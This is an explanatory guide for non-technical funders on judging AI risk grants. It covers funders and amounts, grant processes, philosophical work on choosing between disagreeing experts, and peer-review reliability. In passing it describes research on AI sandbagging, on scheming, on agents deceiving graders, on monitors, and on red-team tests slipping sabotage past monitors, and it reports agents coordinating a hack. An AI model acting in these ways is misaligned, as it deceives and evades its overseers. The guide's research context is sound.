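# How non-technical grantmakers can evaluate AI risk work

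## What a funder of AI risk work has to judge

AI risk work is research, policy work, teaching and campaigning meant to lower the chance of serious harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropy pays for a large part of it, so its direction depends heavily on grantmakers, the donors, foundation employees and advisers who investigate grants or decide on them. Some grantmakers are specialists who can do machine-learning or AI safety research, or at least assess it closely, but many are not. According to 80,000 Hours' August 2026 career guide, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors who approve grants themselves typically know less about the field than the staff advising them, and care more about whether a grant excites them personally.

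### What the money pays for

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. One branch, interpretability, is the study of a model's internal workings. A typical project would train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to catch an AI agent in the middle of a subtly harmful action. Researchers who build evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They might ask for money to find out whether a model can "sandbag", or deliberately score low on tests for dangerous abilities. Both projects fit the 21 research areas in the *Request for Proposals* for technical work that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, issued in 2025 under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

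Control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developers. For example, Apollo Research won a grant to build monitors that watch AI agents from outside for signs of scheming. It is one of 11 grantees listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). Theorists look for principled reasons to trust a system before anyone has seen it fail. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on such problems.

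Other branches need less mathematics. Governance researchers study laws, institutions and treaties. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 funding call worth about $10 million, could fund a study of how countries other than the US and China could verify an international agreement on AI. Training programmes such as MATS bring new people into the field. MATS began as a student side project with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and now runs cohorts of about 100 fellows. Advocacy groups try to change what governments and companies do. 80,000 Hours lists one campaign, which stopped a moratorium on state-level AI regulation in the US, among the field's most influential donor-funded work.

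### Who pays, and how much

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' count. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organization's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than a hundred times what all donors gave in 2017.

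The table below is based on the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small open grant platform. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts all the published grants from two funds.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own plan |
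| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | Its stated ceiling, for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled donors, UK and Sweden) | not given | $100M | Target in a job posting |
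| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz) | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons (shared rounds for several donors) | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (urgent gaps) | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training body with fast grants) | about $0 | $11M | Projection from giving to November |
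| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor Jan Beckers) | not given | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over 3–7 years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from giving to November |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate from money its predecessor had left |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but it counts some money twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot funds individuals. Most of the rows are plans or guesses, and they change quickly. In August the same digest listed Longview at $350 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30 million. Coefficient's share of the total, a little over half, is more reliable. Governments also contribute through programmes such as the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) set up with companies and foundations.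 It has £27 million and has named its first 60 awards.

Much more money may follow. Anthropic has listed on the stock market at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That figure is a modelled projection that covers all causes and assumes OpenAI lists too, and AI safety's share of it is unknown. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money could also shrink before it arrives, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of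 existing donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz already depends on AI.

People who can investigate grants may be scarcer than money. In March 2026, Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient for Astralis this year, put the world's supply at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, a low-confidence estimate that took him twenty minutes. It may well be too low by now, since Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams alone. Even with 60, each would have to grant about $30 million a year. The claim of a shortage comes mostly from funders that are hiring, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which repeats it, but the amount each person would have to grant also suggests a shortage.

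### From proposal to recommendation

Applicants to Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Coefficient then asked promising applicants for research plans, a budget, a timeline and a description of their organisation. Grants were typically between $50,000 and $5 million. For a small grant, those documents and a short video call were likely to be enough. For a larger one, the investigator also raised their biggest doubts with the applicant. Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal and paid only after legal checks.

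Coefficient Giving says its grants pass through several stages. The investigator first talks with the potential grantee and sends a short note to senior staff. If senior staff agree that the idea deserves a closer look, the investigator researches it in depth and writes a longer case for the grant. Based on that write-up, leadership decides whether to give "conditional approval", which is the real decision on whether to recommend the money. Formal approval comes later. Once the grant is running, staff and the grantee talk roughly every six months, and these conversations are central to the decision on renewal.

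Applicants supply most of the information and have a reason to make their work look good, so grant investigators also call former colleagues and neutral experts. According to 80,000 Hours, investigators judge cost-effectiveness mostly by rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the record of similar grants. Rough calculations help with smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference. The investigator may also change the grant by paying for only part of the work or by promising more money if the team reaches a milestone.

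Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy, said its investigations took anywhere from a week or less to more than nine months. It has since cut steps from the process. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, and Tsimerman's $10 million grant took 12 days from first conversation to approval. The person who signs off has often not been persuaded of the grant's merits. Under a rule in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, up to 40% of a programme officer's portfolio could consist of grants that senior staff might not think were good ideas, as long as they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. In such cases, the approver is judging the investigator and the memo more than the research.

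All this assumes that the funder is responding to applications, which is called passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, the funder first decides what is missing and then looks for someone to build it. Hazell, while at Coefficient, suggested and funded a fellowship in practical policy skills at a policy institute that had considered the idea but not acted on it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) takes this approach on a larger scale, with an open call for founders of new safety organisations. A grantmaker who came up with a project has already decided, alone, that it matters, and is poorly placed to notice if it doesn't.

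### Six questions inside one

The question "Is this a good grant?" is too broad to answer or delegate. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) groups Open Philanthropy's internal checklist under headings such as leadership, cost-effectiveness and reservations. For AI risk work, a different division into six parts is more useful because the parts require very different amounts of machine-learning knowledge.

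**Is the threat model credible?** A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Coefficient's 2025 call described two. In one, companies, governments or armies give wide influence to AI agents of roughly human ability, and the agents turn out to have goals that conflict with their developers'. In the other, systems far beyond human ability defeat safety techniques that worked on weaker ones, for instance by deceiving the people who grade them. Judging either takes a moderate amount of machine-learning knowledge, but a non-specialist can list the steps and check which have been observed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. This is evidence that agents can act together against an outside target, and much weaker evidence that they hold lasting goals of their own. It is harder to judge how likely one step makes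 the next without knowing how training shapes a model. Specialists also disagree, some of them about whether the risk is real.

**Is the work relevant?** Research is relevant if, assuming it is sound, it would reduce the risk it targets. A grantmaker can check this by spelling out its theory of change, the chain of steps from the project to the lower risk. For the probe described earlier, the steps might be that the probe detects harmful actions in the laboratory, it still detects them in newer and larger models, an AI company installs it, and someone at the company acts on its alarms. Only the first two steps require machine-learning knowledge to judge. The others depend on cost, incentives and management, which a former regulator may judge better than a researcher.

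**Is it sound?** Research is sound if it is correct and competently done, and a proposal is sound if its planned method could answer the question. Non-specialists are least equipped to judge this. For example, a lie-detection probe may score 99% on its test examples because it has learned to recognise the wording of scripted lies, and then miss real ones. To suspect this, a reader has to know how researchers build such examples and which comparison would expose the fault, because the fault doesn't show in a fluent proposal.

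A funder has to judge relevance and soundness separately, because a study can have either one without the other. A careful, reproducible study of how often chatbots misunderstand a question may be perfectly sound, but it is nearly irrelevant to a funder worried about AI systems that competently pursue goals of their own. Coefficient excluded work on honest mistakes from its 2025 call for that reason, expecting such mistakes to fade as models improve. A test of a control system, in which one team plays a hostile AI and tries to slip sabotage past another team's monitor, is highly relevant to the same funder. But if the attacking team tried only crude tricks, a low rate of successful sabotage is weak evidence that the monitor works, and the study is unsound. A non-specialist has a fair chance of noticing that the chatbot study is irrelevant, but almost no chance of noticing that the attack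 was weak. A specialist who is asked only whether the research is good may well approve the chatbot study.

**Can this team do it?** Anyone who has hired people can assess references, past projects, staff turnover and whether a budget is realistic, and 80,000 Hours treats a record of successful hiring as a good sign in a grantmaker. Its guide gives a composite example of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates, and who has since had anger-management training. Machine-learning knowledge doesn't help with that decision, but it does help in judging whether a researcher has the technical ability the plan assumes.

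**Would it happen anyway?** Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would do 100 units of good if it started now. Without the grant, there is a 60% chance that another funder would pay for it later, when it would do only 50. The expected good without the grant is 30, so the grant adds 70. In those 60% of cases it also frees the other funder's money, and if that money does 40 units of good elsewhere, the grant adds another 24. The chance that someone else would fund a project is therefore a reason to mark a grant down, but seldom a reason to count it as worthless. Delay can also do harm. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major lab who started an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers, and a slower funder would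 probably have lost them.

Estimating these chances requires almost no knowledge of machine learning but a good deal of knowledge about other funders. Because one foundation, Coefficient, supplies over half the money, the first thing to find out is usually whether it has seen the proposal and what it decided. A project that several funders have passed over may have a flaw they noticed, a problem known as adverse selection, or the proposal may have sat unread.

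**Could it do harm?** Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they now regard as harmful, including advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Someone with political experience can foresee the backlash. But a non-specialist will probably miss that research is unsound and could discredit an approach, or that publishing a test for dangerous abilities could also teach people how to bring those abilities out. The question comes up often. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. For comparison, the main round that year ended with 115 recommended grants.

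## How a non-specialist can choose between specialists

A grantmaker who can't tell whether a proposal is sound will usually ask a specialist. If two specialists give opposite answers, the grantmaker has to decide which to trust without the knowledge needed to settle the question. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem in *Experts* (2001). Specialists can judge one another more easily because each can compare a colleague's opinions with their own. A novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and is more like a juror hearing two witnesses who contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how well they can see. Goldman looked for similar checks on people who claim to have knowledge.

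Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had written that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. Goldman answers that people who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have their own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good, or at least better than a rival's.

In an invented case, a team wants $400,000 to train a probe that would detect when an AI agent is taking a harmful action. The funder asks two researchers for memos on the proposal. Hill expects the method to work. Brandt expects the probe to learn the wording of its staged examples and miss real harmful actions, as can happen with lie-detection probes. Both have doctorates in machine learning and have published on probes, and the funder can't follow the technical part of either memo.

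### What a novice can check

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth only people in the field can assess, and exoteric ones, which anyone can check. An esoteric statement may be in plain English. The funder understands what it means for a probe to pick up on wording but can't tell whether this one will. But Brandt also claims in the memo that the team has tried its probe only on its own examples, and the funder can check that by asking the team. If the claim is false, the funder learns that Brandt has been careless at least once.

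A statement can also move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he was writing in 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day anyone outdoors in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it does. Someone who repeatedly predicts such events correctly must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy.

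A funder can use this by asking for predictions. Suppose an outsider writes 200 new examples of harmful actions. Hill predicts that the probe will catch at least 80% of them, and Brandt predicts less than half. Only a specialist is qualified to answer the question before the test, but the funder can read the score afterwards. One correct prediction could be luck, so Goldman gives more weight to repeated success and to questions with many possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon. Specialists still need to choose the 200 examples, since easy ones would favour Hill. The funder should therefore get both researchers to accept the test before anyone runs it.

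### The five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can go by: how the experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, how people who judge experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and their track record.

The funder might have Hill and Brandt answer each other in writing. The funder can't tell whether a rebuttal is correct but can see whether there is one. If Brandt answers every point of Hill's, and Hill never addresses the problem of wording, that is some evidence that Brandt knows the subject better, and so indirectly that Brandt's conclusion is right. Goldman also considers quick and smooth replies, but he trusts them much less because a well-coached witness can produce them too. A written exchange reduces a good talker's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Experimenters have since studied how well lay judges do when they hear two opposed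 arguments.

To get an appraisal, the funder would ask a third party about the two researchers rather than the proposal. Someone who has hired people to build probes could say whose judgement has held up and whose results other teams have reproduced. Goldman treats credentials as the same kind of appraisal, since experts awarded the degree after checking that the student had mastered the field. Credentials don't help here because Hill and Brandt both have doctorates.

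A specialist's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Suppose Hill has written papers with the lead applicant, and Brandt has asked the same funder to pay for a competing method. If only one of them had an interest, the funder could lean towards the other. Because both do, the funder has mainly learned that it should look for a third opinion.

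A bias that runs through a whole field is harder for an outsider to see. Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, especially when addressing outsiders. Hill and Brandt disagree about the probe, but both benefit if the funder believes AI is dangerous, so their agreement that it is dangerous is weaker evidence than it seems. A funder who wants to test that claim should ask someone whose salary doesn't depend on the answer.

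Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five. He means a record of correct answers, which publications and prizes show only indirectly. If Brandt said two years ago that an earlier probe would fail on newer models, and it did, that counts in his favour on this proposal. It is weak evidence about whether AI companies will install probes, since he may never have made a prediction about that. A good record can also help a funder decide whom else to trust. A researcher known to be usually right can appraise others, and the people they trained probably share some of their skill. But few researchers write down dated predictions, and Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally be able to find out how the rivals have done.

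### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among experts seems the simplest of the five to use, since the funder only has to count how many specialists agree. The count's value as evidence depends on how well each specialist tells sound proposals from unsound ones and on whether they reached their judgments independently.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the funder starts at even odds that the probe proposal is sound. Each specialist endorses 60% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the proposal is sound, so it raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If three specialists judge independently and all endorse the proposal, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the second and third merely echo the first, they would have endorsed the proposal whether or not it was sound, so the probability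 stays at 75%.

In general, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(second endorses, given that the first did and the proposal is sound) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first did and the proposal is unsound)

For a perfect echo, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. Goldman points out that an imperfect echo can give the same ratio. If the second specialist agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether or not the proposal is sound, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Most real cases lie between an echo and an independent judgment. If the second and third specialists each hear that a respected colleague is in favour, and then agree 90% of the time when the proposal is sound and 45% when it isn't, each of them doubles the odds. The final odds are 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

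By the same arithmetic, a majority can be wrong. A specialist with these habits withholds endorsement from 40% of sound proposals and 80% of unsound ones, so a refusal halves the odds that the proposal is sound. Suppose three specialists endorse a proposal, but two of them just repeat the first, and two others refuse after each reading it alone. The odds are 3 × ½ × ½, or 3 to 4, so the proposal is more likely unsound than sound despite the three-to-two vote in its favor. An endorsement from someone who endorses 95% of sound proposals and 90% of unsound ones barely changes the odds, although their refusal would halve them, so it helps to ask an adviser who recommends a proposal how many they advised against last year.

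Specialists' opinions may not be independent even if the specialists have never spoken to each other. Goldman notes that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. If they all say that a particular chicken is male, the chance that they are right is still 90%, because any one of them would have given the same answer alone. Similarly, if three reviewers judge probes by the same standard test, all three will miss any flaw that the test doesn't detect.

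Barnett proposes asking how well someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second. Two good judges will often agree simply because both are good, so the funder has to ask this twice, once supposing the proposal is sound and once supposing it isn't. He also describes someone who asks three reliable friends a question and adopts their most popular answer. That person is reliable, perhaps more so than any of the friends, but adds nothing for a listener who has already heard all three. A well-connected adviser who reports what people in the field think may also add nothing if the funder has already consulted those people.

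The problem is milder when experts rely on the same material. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe two experts who separately read the same new book and reach the same view of it. Each has tested the book against their own knowledge, so their two opinions together count for more than one.

### Coady's objection

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains that the main idea is meta-expertise, the ability to tell who the experts are. A climate scientist who takes a colleague's result on trust has still chosen that colleague over others, and is better placed than a layperson to make that choice. On this view, a majority made up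 mostly of experts who follow others can deserve more trust than a minority who each worked through the evidence alone.

Suppose the first specialist is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good one endorses 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, and a mediocre one endorses 40% and 30%. The averages are 60% and 20%, as in the probe case, so the endorsement alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that the proposal is sound. Now suppose a second specialist, who hasn't read the proposal, follows good colleagues 90% of the time and mediocre ones 30%. If the second specialist also endorses it, the odds rise to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%. Coady is therefore right that a follower's agreement can add evidence.

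But any number of such followers can at most convince the funder that the first specialist is a good one, whose endorsement is worth odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. They can't raise the odds to 27 to 1, because none of them would notice a mistake that the first specialist missed. Barnett adds that the second specialist's agreement is evidence only because it reveals a favourable opinion of the first. A funder who already knows of that opinion learns nothing more from the agreement. It is therefore better to ask directly, "Have you read this, or do you trust the person who did?"

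### Anderson's tests

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson proposed tests that a person with a high-school education and a web browser could use to assess experts. She had climate change in mind. The person judges each expert's expertise, honesty and responsibility in argument, then checks whether the experts who pass have reached a consensus.

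She ranks expertise on a ladder of eight steps. Laypeople are at the bottom, and scientists with a doctorate in another field are on the third step. Above them are people with relevant skills from outside the field (a statistician checking the statistics, for example), then people with a doctorate in the field, then people who regularly publish in it. The top two steps are for researchers whose work others in the field build on, and for the field's leaders. She judges the upper steps partly by citations, which are an imperfect proxy. Trust should rise steeply over the last three steps. The ladder doesn't separate Hill from Brandt, who both publish regularly on probes, but a funder who used it wouldn't give a famous physicist's opinion of the probe the same weight as theirs.

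Anderson judges honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. Her tests of responsibility are more useful for the probe case because they deal with conduct a funder can observe. Researchers fail them if they refuse without good reason to share data or methods, take their claims to the press before showing them to other experts, or keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation.

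Her example is a man who denies evolution and says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener needs no knowledge of biology to see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist. If he had said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, he would have been wrong but passed the test. The test therefore detects evasion but not a confident false answer. In the probe case, Hill might show that rewording all the examples doesn't change the probe's score. If Brandt just repeats that the score depends on the wording, the funder can count that against him. If he objects that the new wording was too close to the old, the funder again needs help to judge the reply.

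Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement where there is no consensus. A funder can't follow that advice for long, because few individual proposals will ever have a consensus behind them, and waiting for one in effect turns the proposal down.

### Levy's argument that the criteria need expertise

Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that tests like these point to the right things, but that novices still can't use them as Goldman and Anderson hope.

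1. Novices can't settle a dispute between experts on the evidence, so they have to assess the experts.
2. To be a solution, the criteria must give novices grounds for telling well-placed trust from badly placed trust. It isn't enough that people do in fact use them.
3. In a dispute that persists, each criterion leads to a further question about the field. Did this rebuttal really answer the point? Is this much deference between scientists healthy? Was the prediction a fair test?
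4. Only people with expertise can answer those questions reliably. Experts who rule on matters outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing, are often wrong, and novices who do it can hardly be better.
5. So the criteria give novices no independent grounds for trust. They only extend the trust that novices already have to new people and claims.

Most of the work is in the third step. On agreement, Levy points out that all scientists rely on colleagues whose work they can't check, and that the right amount of reliance differs even between neighbouring specialities. An outsider who sees researchers deferring to each other therefore can't tell whether this is groupthink or ordinary science. On track record, he notes that if a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads but not whether you needed them. Similarly, a researcher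 whose probes perform as promised has shown skill at building probes, but not that probes make anyone safer.

The fifth step explains why checking credentials so rarely settles an argument. People who doubt climate change also respond to credentials, but they trust different institutions to award them. Suppose a funder gets an adviser's name from a friend, asks that adviser for referees, and then asks the referees whom else to consult. If Levy is right, the funder has made only one decision about whom to trust, and the later steps depend on it even though each will feel like a new check.

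### How much expertise it takes

Levy's fourth step treats expertise as something a person either has or lacks, at least for the purpose of judging a dispute. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a level in between, which they call interactional expertise. It is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it, and people acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, physicists could not reliably tell his answers to technical questions from a fellow physicist's. Goldman similarly says that a person can be an expert in a weak sense by knowing what evidence exists and what the leading researchers think of it.

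Collins and Evans claim that interactional expertise is enough for peer review. Reviewers have rarely done exactly the kind of work they review, and they judge it using a language they share with the people who did it. If that is right, a grantmaker who has spent years in conversation with AI safety researchers could review proposals without ever having trained a model.

The objection is that reviewers from a neighbouring speciality are still practitioners. They have watched their own experiments fail, and may have learned from that to spot which comparison is missing from someone else's. Their ability to review work slightly outside their own doesn't show that a person with no practice at all could do it. Collins's test doesn't settle the question either, because a person can sound right to physicists and still be wrong about a new proposal. A fluent grantmaker would recognise Brandt's objection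 about wording if others were already raising it, but might well not come up with it.

Fluency helps a grantmaker gain some of the knowledge Levy says novices lack, such as who defers to whom, who trained together, and which published results insiders privately doubt. But the grantmaker learned the language from the people they now have to judge, and has probably picked up some of their assumptions.

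### What survives for a funder

Levy concedes that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the judge can start from what the experts agree on. He also accepts that the criteria help identify cranks, and that extending trust from good sources to new ones has some value. But he denies that the criteria can help someone who doesn't know where to start, or expose a skilled imitator of expertise.

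His examples are mostly long public disputes, and people with money at stake have deliberately prolonged some of them. He argues that if a criterion could easily settle such a dispute, someone would have used it already. That reasoning is much weaker for a grant proposal that arrived last week, because quite possibly nobody has yet asked Hill about the papers she wrote with the applicant, or asked the team whether outsiders have tested the probe.

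Unlike a newspaper reader, a funder can also produce new evidence. Working out who copied whom in an existing consensus is very hard. It is much easier to send a proposal to three people who haven't discussed it and collect their verdicts before they talk. They may still share teachers and blind spots, but they can't have copied each other's verdicts. If Hill and Brandt agree on a test beforehand, they will also have less to dispute about whether it was fair. The funder can then rely on a test that both accept, and doesn't have to judge between them until the test has been scored.

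The criteria remain useful mainly because a funder doesn't need to know who is right. Levy and Goldman disagree about whether the criteria can give a novice independent grounds for trusting one expert over another, but a funder only needs to make better choices than it would have made without asking. Suppose the $400,000 is worth spending if the proposal has more than a 60% chance of being sound, and three specialists endorse it. The funder can't tell whether they are independent. On the earlier numbers, the probability is 75% if two of them are repeating the third and 96% if all three are independent, so the grant is worth making either way, and the funder can leave Levy's hard question about deference unanswered. If a better use for the money raised the bar to 80%, the decision would depend on whether the specialists were independent, and it would be worth paying a fourth reviewer with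 no ties to them.

This doesn't fully answer Levy's objection, because the calculation assumes that each endorsement triples the odds, and the funder has to estimate that figure. A funder can do so from a record of past advice and its results, but a newcomer has no such record and has to trust somebody's word about who is good. If the newcomer trusts the wrong person, the specialists that person recommends may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the newcomer more confident in it.

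## Outside expert review and how reliable it is

In an outside review, a funder sends a proposal or finished research to specialists who aren't on its staff and asks for their written opinions. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016 with papers from MIRI, an AI safety research institute. The reviewers only advise, unlike standing panels that allocate the money themselves. Government funders and scientific conferences have used such reviews for decades, and researchers have measured how much the reviewers agree.

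### Whom to ask and what to ask them

The $400,000 probe proposal needs at least two kinds of reviewer. People who have built probes can judge whether it is sound, and someone who has run monitoring at an AI company or worked on the threat model can judge whether it is relevant. If the funder sends everyone the same general request, each reviewer will answer partly outside their own field, and the funder won't know which parts to discount.

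A busy researcher who is asked "Is this good?" might reply that the team is strong, the topic is timely, there are some concerns about the data, and on balance the researcher leans towards funding it. The funder can't tell whether the concerns would make the project fail or take a week to fix. It also doesn't know whether the researcher checked the method, or was comparing the project with other probes or with everything else the money could fund.

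Scores from different reviewers can be hard to compare. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) re-enacted the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The reviewers all had the same instructions but gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses, so a 3 from one person could describe the same proposal as a 5 from another. Each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

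More specific questions make the answers easier to compare and check. For the probe, the funder might use these:

| Instead of | Ask | Whom |
|---|---|---|
| Is the method sound? | If the probe does well in the team's tests but misses real harmful actions, what is the likeliest reason? Would the planned tests reveal it? | People who have built probes |
| Any concerns? | What is the most serious flaw? Is it fatal, or could the team fix it, and how long would that take? | People who have built probes |
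| Will it work? | How likely is it, in per cent, that the probe will catch 80% of the harmful actions in examples written by outsiders? | People who have built probes |
| Is it important? | Suppose it works exactly as described. Who would do something differently, and what might stop them? | Someone who has run monitoring at an AI company |
| Is it worth funding? | Here are two projects we funded last year. Would you give either of them this money first, and why? | Someone who knows the threat model |
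| How sure are you? | Which parts did you check yourself, and which did you take on trust? | Every reviewer |

The last question resembles one on the 2021 reviewer form for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form, which asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 5 meant they had checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and a 2 meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. A favourable review with a confidence of 2 is almost no evidence that the work is sound, but a funder who hadn't asked about confidence would read it like any other favourable review.

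### Pay, anonymity and conflicts of interest

NeurIPS doesn't pay its reviewers, but a funder should probably pay anyone it asks to check a method properly. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers whose role required an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, contrary to what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people can reasonably disagree, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

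It also helps to give reviewers enough time. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found signs that late reviews for the 2014 NeurIPS conference were shorter, more favourable and less confident. Proper reviews can cost little compared with the grant. Three reviewers who each spend eight hours on the probe proposal at $150 an hour would cost $3,600, less than 1% of the $400,000 grant.

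Anonymous reviewers can be blunt about applicants who may later judge their own work. Hiding applicants' names from reviewers keeps a famous name from swaying the review. NeurIPS hides both sides' names, but a funder can't hide the applicants completely because it also has to judge the team. It can send the method section without names to the people assessing soundness, and ask referees about the team separately. In a small field, some reviewers will guess who wrote the proposal anyway.

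The field is also so small that conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Anyone able to judge a probe has quite possibly taught, worked with or competed against someone on the team. A funder that excluded everyone with a connection might have nobody left, so it should ask each reviewer to declare joint papers, shared employers and rival applications before reading the proposal. Close collaborators and direct rivals can still supply facts, but the funder shouldn't count their verdicts. If that leaves too few reviewers, the funder can add one from a related speciality or another country.

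Reviewers should send in their verdicts before they see anyone else's. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* cites studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within panels without making the final scores more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest this may be because people move towards the most senior person's opinion, or the first one given, without learning anything. Discussion is still useful for sharing facts, so once the verdicts are in, the funder can send every reviewer an anonymous list of all the flaws found and ask whether they want to change their verdict and why.

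### How often reviewers agree

Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. But NIH had already funded all 25 applications, some of them after revision. The experiment shows that reviewers couldn't rank good proposals against each other, but it doesn't show whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones.

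*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from other things, such as who reviewed them. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals too, but the reviewers saw half of them in earlier versions that NIH had turned down.

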